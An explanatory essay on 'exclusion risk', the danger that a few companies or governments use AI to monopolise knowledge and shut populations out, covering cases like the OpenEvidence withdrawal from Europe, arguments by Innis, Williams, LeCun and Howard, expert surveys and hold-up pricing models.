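# Exclusion risk: could AI systems monopolise the world's knowledge and access to it?

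## What exclusion risk means

Exclusion risk is the danger that a few companies or governments will come to control so much of the world's useful knowledge through artificial intelligence (AI) that they permanently or near-permanently deny it to large populations. Most writing on the dangers of AI concerns either human extinction or harm that existing systems already do, such as a biased program rejecting a loan application. Exclusion differs from both. Humanity survives and some people do very well, but everyone else loses the means to learn what those people know.

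European doctors experienced a mild form of exclusion in 2026. OpenEvidence, an American company, runs a free service that answers doctors' clinical questions using medical journals. It claims 40% of US doctors as daily users and 18 million consultations in a single month, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. At the end of April, the company withdrew the service from the UK and EU. In a notice on its site, reproduced in HLRNet's *OpenEvidence* (2026), it cited "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the EU's AI Act. The terms of use still barred the UK, the EU and the European Economic Area on 4 November, when a competing service checked them for iatroX's *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026). Meanwhile, Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported in September that one OpenEvidence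 model had scored 100% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and that the company was offering US clinicians three new models free.

Doctors in Europe still have other sources after OpenEvidence's withdrawal, though the editor at Telecare Aware thought it would hurt physicians by blocking a reliable one. They can read the journals behind OpenEvidence as easily as before, and iatroX points UK doctors to its own free answers and to BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference with national access arrangements in England, Scotland and Wales. The loss would be much greater if those alternatives had already disappeared and nobody in Europe could build a replacement.

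### The four steps

A full case of exclusion requires four steps: concentration, dependence, denial and durability. If any one is missing, the danger is smaller and more familiar.

Concentration means that few parties control the systems people learn from. Counting products is a poor way to measure it, because fifty apps may run on one company's model, and ten companies in one country may be subject to the same export rule. A better measure is the number of parties that could independently decide to give someone access. By this measure, OpenEvidence is not a monopolist even in the US. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that OpenAI also offers verified US clinicians a free tool for medical research and plans to extend it to other countries.

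Dependence means that other ways of getting the same knowledge gradually disappear. For example, a hospital might cancel its reference subscriptions because staff have stopped using them, or a website that publishes answers might close because too few people visit it. Some writers fear a broader "knowledge collapse", in which reliance on AI narrows what a whole society knows. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, and it may be hard to notice while the AI service still works.

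Denial is the deliberate step, in which the holders refuse some people or charge more than those people can pay. They may do this for commercial reasons, because a government orders it, or because they fear misuse. OpenEvidence blamed the rules of the places that lost its service. Poorer places are not always the first to lose access, and a doctor in Kigali may now have a tool that a doctor in Munich lacks. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a pilot that gives clinicians in Rwanda free access to OpenEvidence. The company is also working with the AI developer Anthropic to reach physicians in low- and middle-income countries across Africa and Asia, as Landi (2026) reported in September in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*.

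Durability means that the excluded cannot catch up. This condition is hard to meet, because patents lapse, prices fall, and rivals copy. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April 2026, it admitted only vetted enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. By early June, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, so the national restriction had lasted only weeks. For a restriction to last decades, something has to stop outsiders from closing the gap. One candidate is a feedback loop in which the holders use their AI to build better AI and pull away faster than anyone can follow.

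The OpenEvidence withdrawal therefore involves denial but little else that makes up exclusion risk, and the denial in the GPT-Rosalind case is not durable. A dominant search engine would be an example of concentration and dependence without denial, because nearly everyone relies on it and hardly anyone is denied access.

Because the steps form a chain, their probabilities multiply:

P(exclusion) = P(concentration) × P(dependence, given concentration) × P(denial, given both) × P(durability, given all three)

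As an illustration, someone who puts each term at 70% should put the whole at about 24%. Each term after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened, which affects how likely it is. Denial is easier in a world with three suppliers than in one with three hundred, and a population that has lost its libraries and experts will find it harder to recover. Estimating the four steps as if they were independent will therefore probably give too low a figure, while anyone who considers only how likely concentration is will end up much too high.

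### Why knowledge can have a fence round it

Excluding people from knowledge seems odd at first, because knowledge doesn't need to be rationed. When a surgeon learns a technique, everyone who already knew it can still use it.

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether they are excludable, meaning that an owner can stop others from using them. Bread is excludable, and eating it uses it up. Street lighting is neither excludable nor used up by the people who walk under it. Subscription television is what economists call a club good, because the broadcaster can cut off anyone who stops paying, but extra viewers take nothing from existing ones. Knowledge starts out closer to street lighting, but people have spent centuries turning parts of it into club goods through secrecy, patents, copyright and journal subscriptions. The knowledge they have left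 open, such as the open scientific literature, is an information commons, which everyone shares and nobody owns. Turning a commons into private property is called enclosure, after the fencing of common land in England.

Older restrictions on knowledge are incomplete. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, and it expires. A library that cancels a journal subscription keeps the printed volumes it already has, and a reader who has understood an article can explain it to a friend.

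An AI model's owner can control access more tightly, depending on where the model runs. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. With a closed model, the owner keeps that file. The user sends a question over the internet, the owner's computers work out a reply, and the owner charges by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The user keeps only the reply. At every question, the owner can check who is asking and from where, and can raise the price, alter the model or stop answering. GPT-Rosalind works this way, with OpenAI setting both eligibility and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* promises eligible organisations the latest versions as they appear, at published prices that took effect on 5 October 2026.

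The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, adapt it and pass on copies, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. A government that regrets the release can stop the next one, but it cannot stop people using copies already in, say, a Nairobi data centre. This matters greatly for exclusion risk because the holder can decide whether to deny access only once, at release.

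Being able to download a model does not remove all exclusion risk. Knowledge is not used up when people share it, but each answer from a model uses some compute, the chips and electricity that AI runs on. Users of an open-weight model therefore don't need permission to run it, but they still have to pay for compute. A model trained in 2026 will also lack discoveries made in 2027 unless the user retrains it or connects it to newer sources. And the models that developers publish may be less capable than frontier models, the most capable of their time. A population with only a two-year-old free model is still excluded from the newest models, and how much that matters depends on what they can do that the old one cannot.

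The harm from exclusion also depends on whether outsiders are denied a tool or the knowledge itself. OpenEvidence restricts access to a tool for finding and summarising published research, but most of the research remains as available as before, so outsiders lose speed and convenience. If a company's AI discovers a drug target and the company keeps the result secret, outsiders may not know that there is anything to look for. This second kind of exclusion is the one that would be dangerous on a large scale.

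### People left out, and knowledge left out

In debates about AI, "exclusion" can also mean that a community's knowledge is missing from a system. A community may have full access to a system that contains almost nothing of its language, farming practice, medicine or law. In *AI, Epistemicide 2.0, and the Future of Human Knowledge* (2026), Victor Motti, who writes about the future, uses "epistemicide" to mean the destruction or systematic exclusion of knowledge, and asks whether AI will support intellectual diversity or further centralise knowledge and authority.

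Lack of access and unsuitable advice need different remedies. A cheaper subscription or an open-weight model might solve the problem for a village health worker who cannot open the service, but free access won't help her if the advice assumes a laboratory that the nearest hospital doesn't have. The Rwandan pilot addresses both problems. Its 45 clinicians get free access and in return flag inadequate answers, so that OpenEvidence can adapt the service to local conditions.

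Exclusion risk, as defined here, is the risk that people cannot reach knowledge. Omitting their own knowledge from a model's training data adds to this risk if people come to depend on the model. While they still consult elders, local archives and regional journals, the omission is only a defect in the model. Once they turn to the model for everything, whatever it lacks becomes hard for anyone to find, including those who paid for access.

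### Beside extinction and present-day harms

| | Extinction | Exclusion | Present-day harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Everyone | Populations outside the fence; those inside may gain | Particular people and groups, such as applicants whom a biased system rejects |
| Can it be undone? | No | In principle yes, with more difficulty as the gap grows | Often, by an appeal, compensation or a corrected system |
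| Typical cause | An AI that pursues its own goals, or people who use AI to build weapons | People who control a working system and keep others out | Skewed data, careless design or careless use |

Exclusion requires an AI that works well and does what its owner wants, whereas fears of extinction often concern an AI that disobeys, and complaints about bias concern an AI that works badly. Better control over AI systems therefore does not by itself reduce the risk of exclusion, and some safety measures increase it. For example, several companies adopted restricted release in 2026, which means limiting a dangerous model to selected users. This lowers the chance of misuse by denying everyone else access to the model.

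In May 2023, a group of AI technologists signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". The philosopher Seth Lazar and two colleagues replied that, going by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*). They were writing about control in general, and exclusion is one thing those people might do.

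The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) offers a useful test of whether exclusion risk is existential. She counts an outcome as existential if it would end humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive, and notes that researchers usually separate such risks from social ones by their scope and by whether people can recover. She describes two routes to catastrophe. The decisive route is abrupt, and its standard example is a superintelligent machine that overpowers humanity. In the accumulative route, smaller disruptions, each survivable, gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

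Exclusion resembles the accumulative route in its early stages because it grows out of ordinary social and commercial changes, and dependence is the kind of slow loss of resilience that Kasirzadeh has in mind. Denial could even be the shock, for example if a country's hospitals, courts and power stations all relied on a foreign model and its owner switched it off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses a similar category that includes power concentration, epistemic erosion, the lock-in of values and human enfeeblement.

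Unlike the accumulative hypothesis, however, exclusion doesn't have to end in collapse. Its most plausible form may be quite stable, with the insiders prosperous and the outsiders poor, sicker than they need be and governed much as before. Whether such a world counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one reads "humanity's potential". The definition would arguably cover a permanent loss of access to new knowledge for nine-tenths of people. It plainly would not cover one region falling thirty years behind and then recovering, even though the four steps would still have held. Exclusion is best treated as a large social risk that can add to an accumulative catastrophe and becomes existential only in its most extreme versions.

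### Concentrated power, and where the taxonomies file the risk

Concentration of power is the nearest established concern and shares the first step, but one can occur without the other. If one company answered the whole world's questions, free and without refusing anybody, it would have immense power over what people believe but would exclude no one. A small group of suppliers could also leave a poor region unserved because there was little money in it, with no wish to rule anyone. Exclusion is about what people can no longer find out, rather than what those with power can do to them, though a population that cannot find things out will have trouble resisting power.

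The standard catalogues of AI risk do not distinguish between the two. The largest, the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Risk Repository*). Exclusion belongs mainly in subdomain 6.1, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The longer note on that subdomain covers nearly all of the idea. It describes how a handful of corporations or governments could monopolise the most valuable AI, how paywalls, language and lack of hardware already keep disadvantaged groups from its benefits, and how people could lose access to essential services once AI runs them.

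The repository covers other parts of exclusion risk under separate categories. Dependence appears under overreliance (5.1) and loss of human agency (5.2), where the worry is that people who delegate their thinking get worse at it. The second meaning of exclusion, systems that serve some groups less well than others, falls under 1.3. Automated censorship is part of 4.1. It involves a system's controller suppressing particular information, which can deny knowledge even to people who still have an account.

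Slattery and colleagues allow one risk to sit in several domains, so exclusion can properly appear in more than one. But scattering it hides that exclusion is an interaction between risks, because overreliance does the most damage when somebody later withdraws what people rely on. They acknowledge that the repository does not capture such interactions, or how likely or severe the risks are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, adopts the repository's subdomains, so the experts' opinions about subdomain 6.1 are about inequality and power in general, not exclusion alone.

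*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and lists 13 categories of society-wide risk and 50 sources of those risks. The lists cover some of the four steps better than others. Concentration matches a category called Power and a source called winner-take-all dynamics. Dependence matches "dependency on providers", which means relying heavily on particular suppliers for lack of alternatives. Durability roughly matches the category of irreversible change. Denial has no entry of its own among the 50 sources, and the only source with "access" in its name is terrorist access, which concerns too many people getting hold of AI.

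Denial of access appears in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used a language model to sort news coverage by the type of risk it described. One category covered the concentration of AI among a few entities or governments, and a separate one covered reductions in the availability of AI systems. The researchers left both out of their further analysis.

Exclusion risk is not a standard term. None of these catalogues uses it as a heading, and no one is documented as having coined it in this sense. The business writer Michael Wright uses the closest wording in *Artificial Intelligence Threatens to Increase Knowledge Inequality*, where he warns that AI and other new technologies "can become points of exclusion" for people without access, skills or resources. People who argue for the idea use the terms power centralisation (in the risk literature), enclosure (among defenders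 of the commons) and knowledge monopoly. The last of these, a notion that goes back to the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis, means that one or a few parties control the means by which others learn things.

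## How the danger has been argued, and how experts rate it

Harold Innis developed the idea of a monopoly of knowledge in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951). His standard example was ancient Egypt, where the script took years of apprenticeship to learn. Almost nobody except priests and scribes could read it, so anyone else who needed the contents of a written record had to go through them.

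The general argument is that a society keeps its most useful knowledge in some medium, and if using that medium takes a rare skill or costly equipment, the few people who can use it decide what everyone else learns. In this account, they use that position to stay in power, and over time they become rigid and suppress new ways of thinking. Controlling the medium therefore gives them control of the society, at least until challengers appear at its margins.

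Innis followed this pattern from Egypt's scribes through papyrus in Rome and the printing press to the newspapers and broadcasters of his own day. Of his main examples, only the scribes come close to full exclusion, since an Egyptian farmer could not read the records at all. An American in 1950 could buy a newspaper for a few cents and read every word, but Innis objected that a few owners decided what went into it and left their audiences passive.

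AI removes the barrier that protected the scribes, since a person who cannot read can still talk to a chatbot. The media theorist Paul Levinson called literacy probably the most significant monopoly of knowledge in history, and he credited public schools with breaking it. But the owner of a closed model can cut off a user who has relied on it for ten years, while nobody can take away the ability to read from someone who has learned it. Innis's history gives some reason to doubt that such control lasts, because new media kept arriving, but people may have to wait a long time, since hieroglyphic writing stayed in use for more than three thousand years.

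### Enclosing the scientific commons

The fullest recent argument, Williams's *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), comes from an astronomy centre. Williams compares AI companies' treatment of the scientific literature with English landowners' enclosure of common land.

English commons belonged to lords, but local people had rights to graze animals, grow some food and collect firewood there. Between roughly 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners turned most of this land into private property, marked it off with hedges and ditches, and ended the old rights. Many of the people who had lived off the land ended up in factories. Williams follows the historian E. P. Thompson in calling enclosure robbery, though he grants that commoners had been desperately poor, that some villages agreed to enclosure and benefited, and that historians still dispute how large the economic gains were.

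Information was harder to treat this way, because one person's reading leaves no less for the next and keeping readers out is expensive. Commercial publishers have tried for decades to own the research process, and Williams describes the result as a stalemate. Publishers can own existing articles, but researchers keep writing new ones, and they choose their topics and review one another's work largely outside the market. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler calls this way of working peer production. It also produced Linux and Wikipedia, and it always depends on people who check contributions and reject bad ones.

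Williams's case that AI ends the stalemate has four parts:

1. The information commons has survived because nobody had the means to turn its wealth into private capital on a large scale.
2. Training a model on the whole internet supplies the means. The motive is there too: AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, and the main sum they have paid back to the people who wrote the material is a $1.5 billion settlement over books.
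3. AI also wears down the people who maintain the commons, by flooding them with poor submissions. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models, and researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025 alone.
4. A new enclosure is therefore feasible, and the economic incentives favour it.

The analogy fails at the second step. Once a landowner had hedged a common, the villager's cow had nowhere to graze, but anyone can still read a physics paper after a company has trained a model on it. Williams admits this, writing that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched", and answers that common wealth is still becoming private gain. That may well be unjust, but it isn't exclusion, because taking value from a text without paying for it does not stop anybody from reading it.

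The third step supports the case more strongly. If exhausted reviewers and volunteer editors give up, the commons stops growing, and people will have to go to the models for anything recent. They would then depend on the models even if nobody had decided to restrict access to knowledge. Williams also discusses a suggestion by the astrophysicist David Hogg that machines might write papers between a hundred thousand and a billion times faster than people. A literature of that size could stay free to read but be useless to anyone without an AI to read it for them. Companies could also keep new discoveries for paying members, a possibility that the economist Cyril Hédoin has analysed in terms of club goods.

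Williams considers the objection that AI gives back to the commons, since it has produced many new mathematical results. He replies that researchers mostly don't work for profit, while the companies selling them AI want to make fortunes. This misses the point, because AI companies could get very rich while adding to the commons, just as a fertiliser company can get very rich while farmers grow more food. Evidence that the companies publish less as their systems discover more would count against them, but Williams offers none.

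### Open assistants and closed models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that AI platforms must be open so that a few companies do not control what every citizen sees. In a talk quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees*, he predicts that people will eventually do everything digital through AI assistants. The assistants will then "constitute a repository of all human knowledge and culture" and be shared infrastructure like the internet.

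LeCun adds that no AI system is free of bias, and he wants many assistants for the same reason people want many newspapers. In a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called concentration through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he had already told Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent researchers who warn about AI, that the regulation they favoured could leave a few companies in control. CFA Institute (2026) reported in January that he does not want a few American or Chinese firms to own the assistants that everyone relies on.

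LeCun assumes, without arguing for it, that the libraries, journals and sites behind AI assistants will wither. Unless they do, assistants could become the main route to knowledge without becoming the place where it is stored. Most people already reach websites through one search engine, and the websites still exist. His main fear, that everyone will get the same slanted answers, is also nearer to Innis's newspapers than to the scribes. Slanted answers would be bad, but people would still have access to knowledge.

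Open models would help with both problems, though less than LeCun suggests, because someone still has to pay for training. Belshaw, in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, quotes a proposal for countries and universities to train one global model together, each keeping its own cultural material at home and exchanging only the model's parameters. CFA Institute points out that participants in this kind of training would still need their own cloud capacity, reliable energy and sustained investment. LeCun was also not a neutral witness, though that doesn't make him wrong. His employer, Meta, had an interest in the outcome because it was giving away the weights of its models when he made most of these remarks.

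Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that requiring AI models to be safe would concentrate access to them. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard claims that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that can't email a blackmail threat. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safe models will end up keeping the public away from the models themselves and allowing only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies will keep the full version, and their lead will grow because they can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build the next one. Howard thinks the damage is tolerable if AI turns out to be an ordinary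 technology, but that the rules will have created a world of "haves" and "have-nots" if it becomes the most powerful technology in history.

This is a better argument for exclusion than LeCun's, because it includes a reason to deny access (safety) and a reason why outsiders would not catch up. It also holds without a law, since a company that restricts a model on its own initiative creates the same gap.

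Howard undercuts this argument in the same essay. He argues that control will fail anyway, because weights are just numbers that people can steal and copy, gamers could pool their graphics cards to train a model together, and any of the world's two thousand largest companies could afford the $100 million or so that a model like GPT-4 cost. If that is right, the exclusion will not last. His two arguments are consistent only if he makes a weaker claim, that licensing shuts out law-abiding people who aren't rich but not thieves, governments or big firms. Even this weaker claim depends on price, because the more it costs to train a leading model, the fewer outsiders can buy their way in.

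Howard would rather regulate uses than models, with liability for people who do harm, mandatory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for equipment such as DNA printers. The dispute between openness and security is mainly about whether such measures would be enough to stop serious misuse. He also thought there was time to find out, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That forecast is hard to rely on now that AI systems are producing the new mathematics Williams mentions.

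Six weeks before that essay, Howard joined Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan in replying to the statement on extinction. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is a more likely danger than a rogue AI, and will arrive much sooner. They also argue that the industry leaders who signed the statement are best placed to gather power through AI, and that the rules these leaders propose would entrench them. Extinction should therefore not dominate the agenda, in their view. They add that any signatory who believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone ought to shut down the data centres at once.

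That last point is hasty, since a company head can sincerely fear the technology and also fear that stopping alone would let somebody worse take the lead. The rest is plausible as an argument about power, but it only partly supports the exclusion risk, because people who want power and wealth do not usually get them by turning customers away. A company would need some further motive to deny access, such as a government order, fear of misuse, or a discovery that is worth more as a secret than as a product.

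### Unequal exposure

Writers on the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, mostly start with the people who would be harmed. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an October 2021 essay in AI Now Institute's *A New AI Lexicon*, Singh and Vale argue that whether a risk is existential depends as much on how exposed people are to a hazard, and how vulnerable they are once it arrives, as on the hazard itself. Exposure and vulnerability differ greatly between rich and poor countries, so a shock that one society absorbs can ruin another. Their examples are autonomous weapons, the loss of offshored work such as call centres, and the environmental damage from mining and electronic waste.

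None of these examples concerns access to knowledge, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a company withdraws a medical AI from two countries on the same day. The country with well-stocked libraries and plenty of specialists has trouble for about a month, while the one that relied on the AI instead of training specialists may have nobody to ask. Singh and Vale stretch the word "existential" by applying it to particular populations rather than to humanity, but their point about vulnerability holds without it.

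Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, give the longer version, published by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. They expect highly capable AI to bring the Global South a harsher economy, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, and deeper cultural subordination, as well as the danger that nobody manages to align the systems with human values. The economic argument is the one that bears most on exclusion:

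- Companies in rich countries and China build the most advanced models, and those countries have the infrastructure and skilled workers to profit from them.
- Many poorer countries earn their living by offering cheap labour, which AI can replace, so companies may bring the work home and automate it.
- The gap in income therefore widens, and with it the dependence of poorer countries on richer ones, which already limits their bargaining power.

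This argument is about who captures the gains, and it could hold even if everyone had the same chatbot. Abungu and colleagues assume that the technology will spread, since recent software and devices have, with few exceptions, reached people all over the world. Their example is Myanmar, where internet access rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. The internet brought people there information and work, but also platforms that others used to spread hatred and disinformation during ethnic violence. On this account, the South's problem is nearly the opposite of exclusion, because powerful systems arrive whether or not its institutions can cope with them.

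Others have made the same complaint more concretely. Poni Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe AI's risks and benefits as unevenly distributed, with Africa more exposed to the harms. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* accepts that the risks from frontier models deserve attention, but points to the much more ordinary harm of credit-scoring systems that keep informal workers from borrowing. In that example, AI excludes people from credit rather than from knowledge.

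Geography is only a rough guide to who is harmed. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that many of the harms people attribute to the Global South also fall on marginalised communities in Europe and North America, because harm depends on who holds power and who can get redress. The OpenEvidence withdrawal, which affected Munich but not Kigali, fits that view better than a simple North-South division.

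### The objection that knowledge keeps getting cheaper

All of these writers have to answer the objection that digital technology has so far made knowledge much easier to get. A Burmese teenager with a phone in 2020 could look up more than a well-connected professor in Yangon could have found in 2000. Proponents of this objection expect such gains to continue because copying costs almost nothing, sellers want customers, and each new medium has eventually reached more people than the last. On this view, a chatbot that explains things plainly, in the user's own language and at any level, looks like the next step.

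LeCun himself makes this case. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech fair he compared language models to the printing press as a means of spreading knowledge. He said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted printing, but mass literacy and the Enlightenment came anyway.

One answer is that what happens "anyway" can take a long time, as his own example shows. The first press to print books in Ottoman Turkish opened in Istanbul in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, although historians disagree about how much of the delay prohibition explains.

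Access can be cheap without being secure. A buyer keeps a book, but can use a closed model only as long as its owner allows. Today's low prices also depend partly on a free web and an open literature, which AI may be weakening in the way Williams describes. And the gap between the public and a few companies can grow even while everyone gains. If the public gets an excellent free tutor and those companies get a machine that makes discoveries, people will know more than ever but still be shut out of what matters most. This is Howard's worry, and falling prices for ordinary answers don't address it.

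Defenders of the objection can reply that people keep an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, just as they keep a book. The disagreement then depends on measurable questions, chiefly how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones and whether free sources of knowledge hold up as AI use grows. The objection seems right about the last thirty years and about everyday knowledge, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a reversal. It is much weaker as a forecast about new knowledge at the frontier, where companies have more reason to keep secrets and users have no older free source to fall back on.

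### How 272 experts rated it

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the others' ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

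Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For every risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are ("business as usual") and once assuming sensible, cost-effective countermeasures. These five risks came out as the most severe:

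| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

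Power centralisation's fourth place means very little, because the severity scores differ by hundredths of a point and the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation, from 12.1% to 24.8%, includes the central estimates for all the others. The ratings do place it in the top group. When the researchers asked the whole panel to pick three top concerns, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

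As the last column shows, experts thought countermeasures would cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, but from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it, and technical fixes don't change that. The panel also agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

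The 18% is for a category covering power and inequality in general, so it should not be read as the chance of exclusion. Somebody who expects mass unemployment and somebody who expects a coup could both give that category a high score. The figure measures how likely a very bad outcome is, so it also can't be used as the probability of the first of the four steps, concentration, in which a few firms dominate. A lasting loss of access would take decades to become apparent, so a study with a five-year horizon could not have tested durability even with a better definition.

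There are also reasons to doubt the absolute size of these estimates. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and kept every one of them above 5% even with countermeasures. The researchers acknowledge that specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer. Of the 826 experts whose responses the researchers could track, 163 took part. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel, which matters because the people most likely to be harmed by this risk live elsewhere. Power centralisation was also among the risks on which the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, since there is no historical base rate to start from.

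The study shows that people who work on AI risk take concentrated power about as seriously as weapons. This helps answer the charge that exclusion is a fringe concern. It doesn't show whether their worry is correct, and a second panel from the same profession would add little.

### What the press reports

Journalists cover the subject far less. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model, identified 47,731 harms described in 16,312 of the articles. Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6% covered societal risks (mainly jobs, the economy and political deception), 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, 7.2% covered existential risks and 1.9% covered environmental ones.

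Concentrated power is missing from those figures because GPT-4o was bad at identifying it. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, and GPT-4o identified only 27% of those they had labelled as concerning power. The hand-sorted sample is therefore the better evidence. It includes 22 harms (2.1%) about the concentration of AI in a few hands, and 28 in a category centred on unequal access to AI. Another 38 concern extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and 140 are economic.

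The counts are so small that a few more or fewer articles would change the order. The sample also leans heavily towards the United States, which supplied 43% of the articles, while four African countries together supplied 4% and Latin America none. It also lacks paywalled articles, so the study may have missed stories about people losing access to knowledge.

Low coverage is weak evidence about the size of a danger. Newspapers need events to report, and for most of this period exclusion offered few. A faked recording of a politician is news the day it appears, but a hospital quietly letting its journal subscriptions lapse is not. The figures are better evidence about public pressure, because a voter who followed AI through these outlets would have read a great deal about lost jobs and deepfakes and very little about who owns the models.

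## Economic models of knowledge that people can be shut out of

Economists model exclusion by specifying what each party wants and can do, then working out what follows. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the models below, so the models cannot show how likely exclusion is. They show which assumptions would produce it, and those assumptions differ a good deal from one step to the next.

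### Journals and AI as club goods

Hédoin's *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era* starts with academic publishing. Researchers write articles for publishers and other researchers review them, all for free. The publishers then sell the journals back to the universities that paid the researchers' salaries, at operating margins that Hédoin puts at 25% to 40%. This has made scientific knowledge a club good, open only to subscribers. Academics know something is wrong with this, but their careers depend on publishing in the journals, so hardly anyone can leave the system on their own.

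AI companies likewise sell what they have made from other people's mostly unpaid writing. Hédoin thinks they could restrict access to knowledge in general, as publishers did with science, by charging high prices or withholding models on security grounds. He grants that AI companies, unlike publishers, add knowledge of their own, have much higher costs and have not yet proven profitable. He also thinks nobody would develop the technology if they couldn't charge for it. He would therefore tax the profits, perhaps to fund a basic income, though he admits this would not restore anyone's access.

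The comparison with journal publishers is weak in one respect, because a publisher owns the copyright in an article and can stop anyone else from selling it. An AI company has no such right over the facts its model has learned, and a rival can train on the same books. In this respect, AI companies are more like publishers of competing encyclopaedias. The comparison works much better for a discovery that a company's AI makes and the company keeps secret. Journals are also an example of how restrictions on access can be lifted. Under open access, anyone can read an article for free, though the author may have to pay several thousand dollars to publish it.

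### The hold-up problem

Hédoin's main economic mechanism is the hold-up problem, in which one party to a deal commits itself and the other then changes the terms. AI companies keep prices artificially low to attract users. Businesses reorganise their work around the service until they cannot perform well without it. The companies then raise their prices, and the businesses have to pay.

Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year on journal subscriptions and two librarians. An AI company offers to do the same job for $20,000 a year, and the hospital accepts. Over the next three years it cancels the journals, and the librarians find other work. Rebuilding the library would now cost a one-off $300,000 on top of the usual $100,000 a year. Over the following five years that comes to $800,000, or $160,000 a year, so the AI company can charge up to $160,000 a year before the hospital would save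 money by leaving. If it charges that much, the hospital pays $860,000 over the full eight years, compared with $800,000 if it had never switched.

The highest price the company can charge is the yearly cost of the customer's best alternative, plus the cost of moving to it spread over the years the customer plans for. Better alternatives therefore bring the price down quickly:

| What the hospital could do instead | Yearly cost | One-off cost of moving | Highest yearly price the AI company can charge |
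|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild its library | $100,000 | $300,000 | $160,000 |
| Run an open-weight model on its own machines | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Move to a rival AI company | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
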